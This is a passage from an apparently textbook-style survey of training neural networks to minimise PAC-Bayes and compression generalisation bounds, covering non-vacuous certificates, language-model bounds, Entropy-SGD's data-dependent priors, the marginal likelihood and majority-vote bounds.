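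The difference was greater in a test with sine curves, where each task provided only ten training points. After 16 training steps, the test loss was 4.05 without regularisation and 2.93 with the learned gap predictor. Lee and colleagues also tried several penalties on the size of the weights, but the best lowered the loss only to 4.00. The gap predictor had been trained on many other sine curves, and it penalised a function that fitted the training points perfectly but was not shaped like a sine curve. Part of its advantage therefore came from information about the task that no norm of the weights could provide.

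In all the experiments, test loss was lower than training loss. The optimiser had pushed the true gap below zero, so lowering the predicted gap did reduce overfitting. The predictor also worked for networks with activation functions and learning rates it had not been trained on, but it became less accurate when the new networks were much larger.

Unlike minimising a generalisation bound, this approach needs held-out data throughout training. It is closer to the method of Keerthi and colleagues, who tuned support vector machines by following the gradient of the validation error.

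## Training networks for the tightest PAC-Bayes or compression bound

Bounds based on norms and margins are usually far too large to certify a real neural network. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated one such bound while training a network to recognise handwritten digits. The bound exceeded 100% before the network had become noticeably better than guessing. Adding a penalty on the norm to the training loss brought the bound below 100% only when the penalty was so strong that the network still misclassified 20% to 30% of the training images. Even then, the bound was no lower than 50%, the error rate of guessing.

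They had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound. Training networks to minimise it gave what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more weights than training examples. The certified networks made about twice as many mistakes as ordinary ones. Later researchers used similar methods to certify image classifiers and language models, sometimes with a much larger loss of accuracy.

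### Learning how much noise the weights can stand

Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why ordinary training works, not to build a better classifier. They suspected that training finds weights surrounded by a large region of other weights that do nearly as well. If so, adding a lot of noise to the weights would do little harm, and a distribution covering the whole region would have a small KL divergence from a broad prior.

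They tested this on MNIST, reduced to two classes (digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9), with 55,000 training images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random starting weights w₀ and train the network in the ordinary way, until it classifies nearly every training image correctly.
2. Replace each trained weight w by a bell curve centred on w with its own variance s. The network now draws all its weights afresh for every prediction.
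3. Use bell curves around the starting weights w₀, all with the same variance λ, as the prior.
4. Adjust w, s and λ by gradient descent to minimise: average surrogate loss + √( [ KL + logarithmic terms ] / 2(n − 1) ).
5. Calculate a certificate for the resulting random network from a tighter version of the bound.

The surrogate loss is a smooth function that is never lower than the error rate. Gradient descent can't minimise the error rate directly because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. The prior variance λ is chosen using the data, from a list fixed in advance, so the logarithmic terms include a penalty for that choice, as in structural risk minimisation.

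Centring the prior on the random initial weights w₀ instead of zero made the bounds much tighter. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, does not change what a network computes, so every network has a huge number of equivalent weight settings. The random start already favours some of these settings over others, and training tends to stay near them.

The table shows the results, with errors and bounds in per cent. Each bound holds with a probability of at least 96.5%.

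| Hidden layers × units | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, bound-trained random network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 17.9 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 18.6 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20.1 |

The random networks had training errors of 2.7% to 2.9%, so they overfitted by only about half a percentage point. The bounds allowed for 13 to 19 points of overfitting. A certificate based on held-out images would have been about 3%.

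The bound was also a poor guide to the best architecture. It was lowest for a single layer of 600 units, which tied for the highest test error under ordinary training. The three-layer network had the lowest test error, whether trained ordinarily or on the bound, but its bound was the second highest. The differences in test error were small, at most half a percentage point.

As a check, Dziugaite and Roy trained one network on random labels and got a vacuous bound. Returning every weight to the prior would have given a better bound, just above 50%, because the training error would have risen to about 50% and the KL divergence would have fallen to zero. Gradient descent raised the training error only from 0.7% to 11.2%. These experiments therefore show what happens when an optimiser lowers the bound, which may not be the same as minimising it.

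### What the KL term does to the weights

For bell curves, the KL divergence is a sum of one charge per weight:

½ × [ s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) + (w − w₀)²/λ ].

The last part is the penalty on distance from the starting weight. The rest is zero when the weight is as noisy as the prior, and grows as the noise shrinks. The total is therefore zero only if the weight is centred on its starting value and is as noisy as the prior. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the prior's width adds about 1.8 to the total, even if the centre does not move.

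In the smallest single-layer network, the total KL divergence after training was 5,144, enough to fix about 2,800 of the 471,000 weights with that precision. Fixing all of them would require a KL divergence of about 850,000, and the square-root term alone would then be about 2.8, or 280%. An ordinary network has no noise, so its KL divergence is infinite. In the slack inequality, it has low risk but infinite slack, so minimising the bound will always select a noisier network.

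The noise does limited harm because most individual weights in a large network have little effect on its predictions. The pull towards the starting weights does harm too, because it prevents the network from fitting the data as closely as it could.

### Certificates and accuracy side by side

The square root in Dziugaite and Roy's objective makes the bound loose when errors are small. Suppose the training error is 1% and the KL divergence plus the logarithmic terms is a hundredth of the sample size. The square-root formula gives a bound of 8.1%, while the exact PAC-Bayes theorem it is derived from gives 3.1%. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* introduced a "quadratic" formula, which gives 3.7% in this example. It also trained networks with an existing "lambda" formula, which has an extra parameter that can be optimised along with the weights.

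Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, compared all three on the full ten-digit MNIST task. They also trained with Blundell and colleagues' objective, which adds a chosen fraction of KL/n to the training loss. The table shows their results in per cent for a small convolutional network with a prior centred on random weights. All the certificates come from the exact theorem, whatever the training objective. The last column shows results for a network with each weight fixed at the centre of its bell curve.

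| Training objective | Weight on KL | Certificate | Test error, random network | Test error, central weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Full | 21.65 | 5.13 | 2.57 |
| Lambda | Full | 22.02 | 3.97 | 2.07 |
| Square root | Full | 22.77 | 8.69 | 4.25 |
| Quadratic | Reduced | 28.24 | 3.05 | 1.93 |
| Lambda | Reduced | 32.41 | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Square root | Reduced | 28.46 | 3.43 | 2.08 |
| Blundell and colleagues | 0.1 | 36.45 | 1.54 | 0.88 |
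| Blundell and colleagues | Reduced | 49.74 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary training | None | – | – | 0.92 |

("Reduced" means multiplying the KL term by 0.001 or 0.0001; the paper gives both figures.)

The network with the best certificate made more than five times as many mistakes as the ordinary one. Removing the noise halved its error, from 5.13% to 2.57% (last column). This suggests that noise accounts for more than half of the loss of accuracy, and that the rest comes from central weights that are worse than those ordinary training produces. The certificate covers only the random network, so it no longer applies once the noise is removed.

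For every objective, reducing the weight on the KL term improved accuracy and loosened the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues explain that with the full weight, training mostly lowers the KL divergence, so the posterior often cannot move far from the prior. The random network with the best certificate had a training error of 5.35%, slightly above its test error, so it did not overfit. With the objective of Blundell and colleagues and a weight of 0.1, the training error was 1.20% and the test error 1.54%. The weaker penalty allowed only about half a percentage point more overfitting and lowered the training error by about four points.

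A very light KL penalty may even help. With the smallest weight, the central network had a lower error than the ordinarily trained network, although the difference was only ten images out of 10,000.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificates to choose settings, taking those with the best certificate in every case except ordinary training. For the objective of Blundell and colleagues, this led them to the heaviest of the five KL weights they tried, and they note that other weights sometimes gave better test results with much looser certificates. In more than 600 runs with the quadratic objective and different settings, however, networks with lower certificates clearly tended to have lower test errors. Those runs used priors fitted to part of the training data, which make certificates much tighter.

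### The 2025 certificates

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) shows how to follow the gradient of the exact theorem's bound without using a simplified formula. It also derives simplified formulas that are tighter than the quadratic one. It uses only priors that do not depend on the data. The table shows its first results on MNIST, in per cent, for a fully connected network.

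| Training objective | Certificate | Test error, random network | Test error, central weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 42.5 | 29.2 | 14.1 |
| New simplified formula | 33.5 | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| Exact theorem | 35.6 | 19.7 | 11.0 |

The exact theorem gives a tighter bound than any simplification of it, but training on it produced a less accurate network than training on the new formula. Training on the exact theorem gave the best certificate for cross-entropy, the surrogate loss in all three objectives, but a worse certificate for classification errors, the one in the table. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that a formula's value matters less than the direction of its gradient, which depends on the relative weight it gives to the training loss and the KL term. The new formula gives the KL term less weight than the exact theorem does, which has the same effect as reducing that weight by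 hand. Chapelle and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about support vector machines, where the position of the bound's minimum mattered much more than its value.

When they changed the objectives to target classification errors, the exact theorem did give the best certificate, at 32.5%. Tuning the weight on the KL term then brought the certificates from all three objectives to 31.5%, almost the same as the 31.55% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported for a similar network trained with the quadratic objective. That network had a test error of 9.2%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training.

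CIFAR-10 is much harder, and guessing among its ten classes gives an error rate of 90%. García-Pérez and colleagues obtained certified error rates of 74% to 76% for networks with four or five layers, with training errors of up to about 60%. They call these the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which is true only for priors chosen without the data. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* mentions early CIFAR-10 certificates three times the test error, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later certified error rates below 20% using priors fitted to the training data. Their ordinary networks, with 9 to 15 layers, had test errors of 14% to 19%.

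With data-free priors, larger networks could not be certified. Their KL divergence was zero after training, which means the posterior was the same as the prior. The optimiser had lowered the objective by returning the network to random noise. The same happened to a five-layer network with only 12,266 weights under two of the three objectives, while the exact theorem gave a certificate of 75.6%.

### Fewer bits, smaller penalty

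A compression bound needs no noise. It charges a model for the number of bits in the smallest file that can reproduce it. If a compressed model takes C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ × √( [ C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ) ] / 2n ),

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. There are 2 to the power C different files of C bits, so the main term is the familiar price of choosing among that many models. The term 2 ln C pays for not fixing the length of the file in advance. The compression method must not depend on the training data, but any such method will do, and a better one gives a better bound. Halving the file reduces the penalty by about 30%.

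In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) applied this to models with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Their loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits.

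This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem applies only to losses with an upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mixed each prediction with a small share α of a uniform distribution over tokens. A larger α lowers the worst possible loss but makes the average prediction worse, so they chose the α that gave the lowest bound.

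Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so they counted each document as one example. With so few examples, the model had to compress to a very small size. They started from random weights and trained only changes to some of the layers, each change being the product of two thin matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). They then restricted these changes to a random subspace, so that between 5,000 and 200,000 numbers determined a network with 124 million weights. They rounded those numbers to 11 or 17 levels and compressed the result. The table shows the losses in bits per token.

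| Model | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA and subspace | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The bound ranked the three compressed models correctly, but the ordinary model was far better than all of them and its bound was vacuous. A loss of 4.35 bits means the correct token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 20, while a loss of 10.53 bits means about 1 in 1,500. A sample from the model with the best bound begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power", whereas the ordinary model wrote a fluent but rambling report about a sports team.

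The slack explains the choice because it was about 66 bits for the ordinary model and 1.6 bits for the best compressed one, a difference much larger than the ordinary model's six-bit advantage.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Increasing n was the best way to reduce the damage. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved a bound that counts every token as an example. They compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Whatever that text is, the expected difference is zero, so the running total of the differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds this total much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms.

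Counting tokens rather than documents makes the penalty much smaller. Suppose each of the 124 million weights takes 4 bits, and the loss is the error rate in picking the next token. The penalty is about 14 percentage points with 9 billion training tokens, but about 440 if the same text is counted as 9 million documents of 1,000 tokens each.

Severe compression therefore no longer gave the best bound. With the new bound, combining LoRA with a subspace gave about 10.4 bits per token, but LoRA alone gave 7.85. Monarch matrices, which restrict the weights much less, gave 7.65. The lowest bound, 7.61, came from rounding the weights of the published GPT-2 model. This model writes good text, so minimising the bound no longer meant choosing a model that could not form a sentence.

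Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on two kinds of number sequence, one generated by short formulas and one random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models' recall of the random sequences fell much faster than their recall of the structured ones. Compressing a language model to fewer bits may therefore remove more of its memorised facts than of its general patterns.

The new bound also holds for a narrower kind of risk. This risk measures how well the model would predict, on average, if the contexts in the training text stayed the same and only the next token were drawn again, so the bound gives no guarantee for new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues estimated this risk for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks, so it does seem to measure something useful. But the correlation comes from a handful of models,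 and it involves the estimated risk rather than the bound.

The bound gave a different ranking. Larger GPT-2 models do better on other tasks, but their bounds were worse. The same was true of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with weights rounded to two bits and 1.2 trillion tokens of text:

| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Bound on next-token error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8 |
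| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 79.2 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3 |

At two bits per weight, the penalty on the next-token error is roughly 6 percentage points for the smallest LLaMA 2 model and 20 for the largest. Subtracting the penalty from each model's bound leaves training errors of about 41% and 38%. The largest model's training error is about 3 points lower, but its penalty is about 14 points higher, so anyone choosing among these models by the bound would take the smallest.

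The earlier paper had found the opposite trend, with slightly better bounds for larger models, at 11.95 to 12.10 bits compared with 12.12 for the smallest. Lotfi and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models give simpler descriptions of the data. In the earlier method, the number of trained values did not have to grow with the network, whereas rounding a published model adds bits for every extra weight. Whether a compression bound favours large or small models therefore depends heavily on the compression method.

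Antibody design gives a more direct comparison. Biologists often start from a known antibody and change a few of its amino acids, so a guarantee limited to known contexts suits the task. Lotfi and colleagues trained three models on antibody sequences, with 94, 212 and 377 million weights. The bounds were 1.62, 2.06 and 2.41 bits respectively, which favours the smallest model. On held-out sequences, the largest had the lowest loss, though only by 0.28 to 0.30.

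### What the certificate is worth

The strongest practical argument for these methods is that they need no held-out data. A hospital with few labelled scans, for example, might prefer to train on all of them. A test set also becomes less reliable when it is used to choose among many models, while a uniform bound already accounts for that choice. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues add that training with a PAC-Bayes objective resists overfitting, since even 1,000 passes through the data did not increase the test error. They leave practitioners to choose between accuracy and a tight certificate.

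On MNIST, the exchange is a poor one. The ordinary convolutional network had an error of 0.92% on 10,000 test images, which certifies a risk below about 1.2% with 97.5% confidence. The best certificate without held-out data or a fitted prior was 21.65%, for a network with an error of 5.13%. Adding the 10,000 test images to the 60,000 training images would reduce KL/n by only a seventh if the KL divergence stayed the same. Even someone who reused the test set to choose among a million networks would need to add only about 3 percentage points to the measured error to bound the risk.

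If data were scarce, held-out images would be more valuable, but the certificate would also be looser. The best-certified network had a KL divergence of about 6,200. With 60,000 examples, a divergence that large still allows a useful bound. With 1,000, it would make the bound vacuous, and the optimiser would have to keep the weights much closer to the prior to avoid this.

The argument is better when the aim is to explain generalisation. A non-vacuous bound proves that a model has learned something that carries over to new data, and a held-out test cannot show why that happens. For this purpose, a loss of accuracy matters mainly if it means that the certified model is no longer the one we wanted to understand. Dziugaite and Roy found that the ordinary weights lay well inside the region covered by the learned noise, so their bound does describe networks near the ordinary one. The connection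 is much weaker for a compressed language model that writes gibberish, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear what the early bounds implied about better models.

García-Pérez and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes bounds in their current form will explain why deep learning works. The KL penalty grows with the number of weights, but the number of directions in which a network's behaviour varies may be far smaller. They suggest designing networks in which these two numbers are closer, or certificates that account for the architecture.

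## Entropy-SGD and priors fitted to the training data

Training on a PAC-Bayes bound usually lowers the KL divergence by pulling the posterior towards the prior, which makes the network less accurate. Moving the prior towards the posterior would lower the divergence without reducing accuracy. But if the prior depends on the training data, the theorem no longer applies, and the value computed as a bound can be lower than the true risk. The training method Entropy-SGD turned out to fit the prior to the training data in this way.

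### Why the prior must not depend on the sample

A PAC-Bayes theorem covers every posterior at once, but only for a prior that does not depend on the training sample. The reason lies in the proof. Write kl(r‖R) for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities r and R. For any single model h, fixed in advance, and a loss between 0 and 1,

average over samples of exp( n × kl( r(h) ‖ R(h) ) ) ≤ 2√n.

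The proof then takes three steps:

1. Average this inequality over models drawn from the prior π.
2. Swap the order of the two averages. For at least a share 1 − δ of samples, the average over the prior is then at most 2√n/δ.
3. Switch from the prior to any posterior ρ, at a cost of KL(ρ‖π).

The result is the exact theorem that supplied the certificates for neural networks:

kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

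The swap in step 2 requires the same prior for every sample. A prior that depends on the sample can give more weight to models whose error on that sample is lower than their true error.

In the earlier example of a million models that guess at random, the luckiest has an error of about 42% on 1,000 examples. A prior with equal weight on every model gives a valid bound of about 51% for it. If someone instead puts all the prior weight on the luckiest model after seeing the results, the KL divergence is zero and the allowance falls from 0.092 to 0.039, the value for a single model. The resulting "bound" of 46% is false because the model's true error is 50%. The slack is now negative, as it can be with a regulariser.

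One legitimate way to adapt the prior, described in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), is to list the possible priors in advance and use a bound that holds for all of them. If each of a million priors gets an equal share of δ, the choice adds ln 1,000,000, or about 14, to the KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy accounted for their choice of variance in this way, but choosing the centre of the prior from a list would add much more. Allowing only ten positions for each weight of their smallest network would add more than a million, far too much for 60,000 examples.

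Dziugaite and Roy (2018) emphasise in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that the prior may also depend on the distribution that generates the data. Usually, though, we know this distribution only through the sample. In 2013, Guy Lever and colleagues addressed this problem with a prior that favours models with low true risk. Nobody can compute this prior, but one can still limit its divergence from a posterior that favours low empirical risk in the same way. This limit does not depend on the distribution, so it is the same for real labels as for random ones. It has to be large enough to cover networks that memorise random labels, which makes the resulting generalisation bound vacuous for networks that do well on real ones.

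### What Entropy-SGD maximises

Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues introduced Entropy-SGD in 2017 to find weights that generalise better than those from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks. It looks for a wide region of low training loss instead of a single low point. Its objective is the local entropy,

F(w) = log ∫ exp( −τ r(w′) − (τγ/2) ‖w′ − w‖² ) dw′,

where r is the training loss. The integral adds up contributions from all weights w′, and a point contributes most if it is close to w and has a low loss. Raising γ narrows the region that counts. Raising τ also narrows it, and makes differences in loss matter more.

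The integral is too hard to calculate, but its gradient points from w towards the average of the nearby low-loss points. The algorithm therefore estimates this average by taking a short random walk around w that favours low loss (20 steps in the original version), then moves w towards it. It repeats this many times and returns the final w as an ordinary network.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, proved what the title states. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound that, for a fixed τ, is lowest when

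τ × (average training loss under ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)

is lowest. The best posterior is again the prior reweighted by e^(−τ r(w)), and substituting it leaves

−log( average of e^(−τ r(w)) over the prior ).

If the prior is a Gaussian centred on w with variance 1/(τγ), maximising the local entropy F(w) gives the same w as minimising the bound over the prior's centre, because the quantity being minimised is −F(w) plus a constant. Entropy-SGD returns this w, so it uses the training data to choose the centre of the prior.

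### The test with random labels

To see whether this matters in practice, Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on the two-class version of MNIST, once with the true labels and once with random labels, on which every classifier has a true error of 50%.

With the existing implementations, both Entropy-SGD and the random classifier that the bound describes rapidly reached zero training error on random labels. The bound therefore failed in practice as well as in theory. If the prior moved all the way to a posterior with no training errors, the KL divergence would be zero, and the formula would give an error bound of 0.015% for 60,000 images, compared with a true error of 50%. With a valid prior, memorising the labels increases the KL divergence. In their 2017 talk *Deep Neural Networks*, Roy and Dziugaite reported a KL divergence of 201,131 and a bound of 135% for their earlier network trained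 on random labels.

The main cause of the overfitting was probably the low noise in Entropy-SGD's random walk, rather than the moving prior. The noise is proportional to √(2/τ), which Chaudhari and colleagues had set to 0.0001 for MNIST, giving a τ of 200 million. The proof of the bound requires τ to be below 2n divided by the range of the loss, or 30,000 for the bounded loss that Dziugaite and Roy used in later experiments. With the noise at 0.01, τ is 20,000, and Entropy-SGD did well on true labels and overfitted little on random ones, even though it was still moving the prior. At 0.005 and below, it overfitted the random labels. The low noise allowed the network to memorise, and because the prior moved too, memorising did not raise the bound.

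### Choosing the prior privately

The proof breaks down because a prior can be tailored to one sample. Dziugaite and Roy repaired it with differential privacy, a concept developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior chosen in this way can reflect broad patterns in the data but hardly any individual example. The theorem becomes

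kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ) ] / n + ε²/2 + ε √( ln(4/δ) / 2n ).

With 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and ε = 0.0327, the last two terms add 0.0007. With ε = 1 they add about 0.51, and the bound is 40% even for a classifier with no training errors and a KL divergence of zero. The privacy therefore has to be very strict.

One can make Entropy-SGD private by drawing the prior's centre at random, with a probability density proportional to e^F(w). The privacy level ε is then 2τ/n times the range of the loss. Dziugaite and Roy set τ to √n, about 245, which gives the ε of 0.0327. They could not draw from this distribution exactly, so they added noise to each step of the algorithm and assumed it had run long enough to give the same result. They call the resulting bounds optimistic for that reason.

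On two-class MNIST, the private method had a test error of about 2% and a bound of about 3%, far below the earlier bounds of 16% to 22% that used a prior centred on random weights. It did not overfit random labels after thousands of passes through the data. But on ten-digit MNIST the test error was 3% to 8%, and by the paper's estimate the private networks had five to ten times the error of ordinary SGD. On CIFAR-10, the best setting gave a test error of about 19% and a bound of about 32%. With another setting, the error fell below 30% only when τ was so large that the bounds were vacuous.

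Dziugaite and Roy suspect that differential privacy is stricter than necessary and makes the networks underfit. Entropy-SGD with a noise of 0.01 supports this, because it probably lacks strong privacy but still generalised well on both kinds of labels.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A simpler solution is to split the training data. The user trains a network on one part and centres a fixed prior on the network's weights, then computes the bound using the empirical risk and sample size of the other part only. The prior does not depend on the examples in that other part, as the bound requires. The posterior can still learn from all the data.

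Training the prior on half the MNIST images lowered the best certificate for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' convolutional network from 21.65% to 1.55%.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, asked what the PAC-Bayes bound adds once the prior has been trained. One could instead stop there, keep the prior's central network and use the remaining data as an ordinary test set. They calculated the resulting test bound for 14 published experiments, all at 96.5% confidence. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

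| Data set | PAC-Bayes bound | Test bound for the prior's centre | Error of the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, half the data for the prior | 19.54 | 17.44 | 16.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 16.67 | 15.60 | 14.90 |
| Spambase | 14.0 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| Bioresponse | 31.8 | 29.1 | 26.1 |
| Electricity | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

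The test bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases, all except the electricity data. A tight bound requires a prior with a small variance, which keeps the posterior almost where it started and gives it little chance to improve on the prior. The method also sets data aside, so it loses the main practical advantage of PAC-Bayes certificates.

### Generalisation that comes from the prior

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest value any posterior can achieve depends only on the distribution of training error among models drawn from the prior. If this distribution were the same for real and random labels, the best bound would be the same too, and it could not be much better than guessing. A good bound on real data therefore needs a prior that already gives enough weight to models that do well on that data.

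They calculated, using one standard bound, that certifying an error of 1.5% with 60,000 examples requires a prior that gives a weight of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to models with a training error below 1.65%. This weight is small, but a model that guesses each digit at random has a chance of less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing so well. If every model in the prior sorted the images perfectly into ten groups and then assigned the ten labels in a random order, the weight would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With 20 perfect groups, each given a label at random, it would be 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too little, so even a prior that could already separate the shapes of the digits might fail.

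A prior trained on half the data easily meets the requirement, since its central network already recognises new digits. That ability comes from ordinary training on the first half. The bound confirms, on the second half, that the network generalises, but does not explain why the training worked.

This does not make every PAC-Bayes bound redundant. Picard-Weibel and colleagues describe a case with two models and 500 training examples, where one model makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. A prior that gives them equal weight has an average error of 25%, but the best posterior has a bound of 6.2%. They also mention data-free priors that favour compressible networks and give tight bounds for real networks, although they credit this more to compression than to PAC-Bayes. Tighter bounds than the one they analysed would also require less of the prior.

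### The marginal likelihood

Bayesian statisticians have long tuned priors with a quantity closely related to local entropy. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior:

p(data) = ∫ p(data | w) π(w) dw.

The marginal likelihood has a built-in bias towards simple models. A model flexible enough to produce almost any data set must spread its probability over all of them, so it gives less to the one that occurred. Many practitioners therefore choose hyperparameters, such as kernel width, by maximising the marginal likelihood on the training data, without a validation set.

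Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, connected this practice with generalisation bounds. Let the loss be the negative log probability of the correct answer, and set τ = n. Then e^(−τ r(w)) is the likelihood of the training data, and the posterior that minimises the bound is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The minimum is the negative log marginal likelihood, apart from scaling and constants. Choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood is therefore the same as choosing the one with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. (As with language models, this unlimited loss has to be modified for the bound to be valid, unless one makes further assumptions about the data.)

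Using the training data to choose a prior from a short list of candidates is legitimate and loosens the bound only slightly. But tuning continuous hyperparameters on that data also changes the prior, and the more of them there are, the closer this comes to Entropy-SGD, which tunes one for every weight in the network.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) studied such a case in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the inputs, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from the result. All the network's weights count as hyperparameters of the kernel, and training usually maximises the marginal likelihood over them. For n training targets y and a matrix K that holds the covariances between them, including noise, its logarithm is

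−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. But if training can also adjust the overall scale of K, the first term always equals −n/2 at the best scale. After that, only the second term can improve, and training can improve it by making the kernel treat the training inputs as similar, even when their targets differ. Ober and colleagues found that the resulting overfitting could be worse than that of a non-Bayesian neural network. Averaging over the network's weights instead of optimising them corrected the overfitting.

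Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) tested the marginal likelihood more widely in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. They found that it could lead to underfitting as well as overfitting when used to tune hyperparameters, and that it could be negatively correlated with test performance when used to compare neural network architectures. One can see why by adding the examples one at a time:

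log p(data) = log p(first example) + log p(second | first) + … + log p(last | all the others).

The early terms measure how well the model predicts when it has seen almost no data. A model with a very broad prior predicts badly at that stage, even if it predicts well after training on the full set. Penalising it for those early predictions can lead to the wrong choice, as uneven slack in a bound can.

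One proposed partial remedy is to leave out the early terms of the marginal likelihood and score only the later examples, given the earlier ones. This conditional marginal likelihood amounts to learning the prior from part of the data and evaluating it on the rest. It tracked performance on new data more closely than the full marginal likelihood and worked better for tuning the many hyperparameters in deep kernel learning.

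## Weighting a majority vote by a bound on its average member

The PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks apply to a random classifier, which draws one model from the posterior for each prediction. If the number of models is limited, they can instead all vote on each prediction, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Random forests, boosting and ensembles of neural networks all combine their members in this or a similar way. The vote is often much more accurate than its members, because one member's mistake does no harm if most of the others are right.

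A bound on the random classifier's error also bounds the majority vote's error, so one can choose the weights by minimising it. In random forests, this nearly always made the vote less accurate than equal weights did.

### The first-order bound

Suppose the weights add up to one, and let W be the total weight of the members that get a given input wrong. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least one half. The average of W over new inputs is the members' weighted average error. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large, then gives

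error of the vote ≤ P( W ≥ ½ )

≤ 2 × average of W = 2 × average error of the members.

This is the first-order bound. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) mention in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* that it is so old and basic that earlier researchers called it "the folk theorem". The members' true errors are unknown, so one computes a PAC-Bayes bound on their average and doubles it.

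The average error does not depend on whether the members err on the same inputs. Suppose three classifiers have errors of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and no two err on the same input. With equal weights, W is one third on every input, so the vote is always right. The average error is one third, which gives a bound of 0.667. Putting all the weight on the best classifier lowers the bound to 0.60 but raises the true error from zero to 0.30.

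Giving the best member all the weight always minimises the average error, however well the others would correct its mistakes. In the slack inequality, the perfect vote has a slack of 0.667, compared with 0.30 for the best classifier alone.

If the prior is uniform, the KL term favours equal weights, but it is too small to make much difference. With 100 members it is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, and the bound divides it by the sample size. The KL term kept neural networks too close to the prior, but here staying close to it would have kept many members contributing to the vote.

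### Counting shared mistakes

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, replaced the average error with a quantity that takes shared mistakes into account. The tandem loss of two members is the probability that both are wrong on the same input. If one draws two members independently, using the voting weights as probabilities, the chance that both are wrong on a given input is W². The average tandem loss is therefore the average of W², and Markov's inequality gives

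error of the vote ≤ P( W² ≥ ¼ ) ≤ 4 × average tandem loss.

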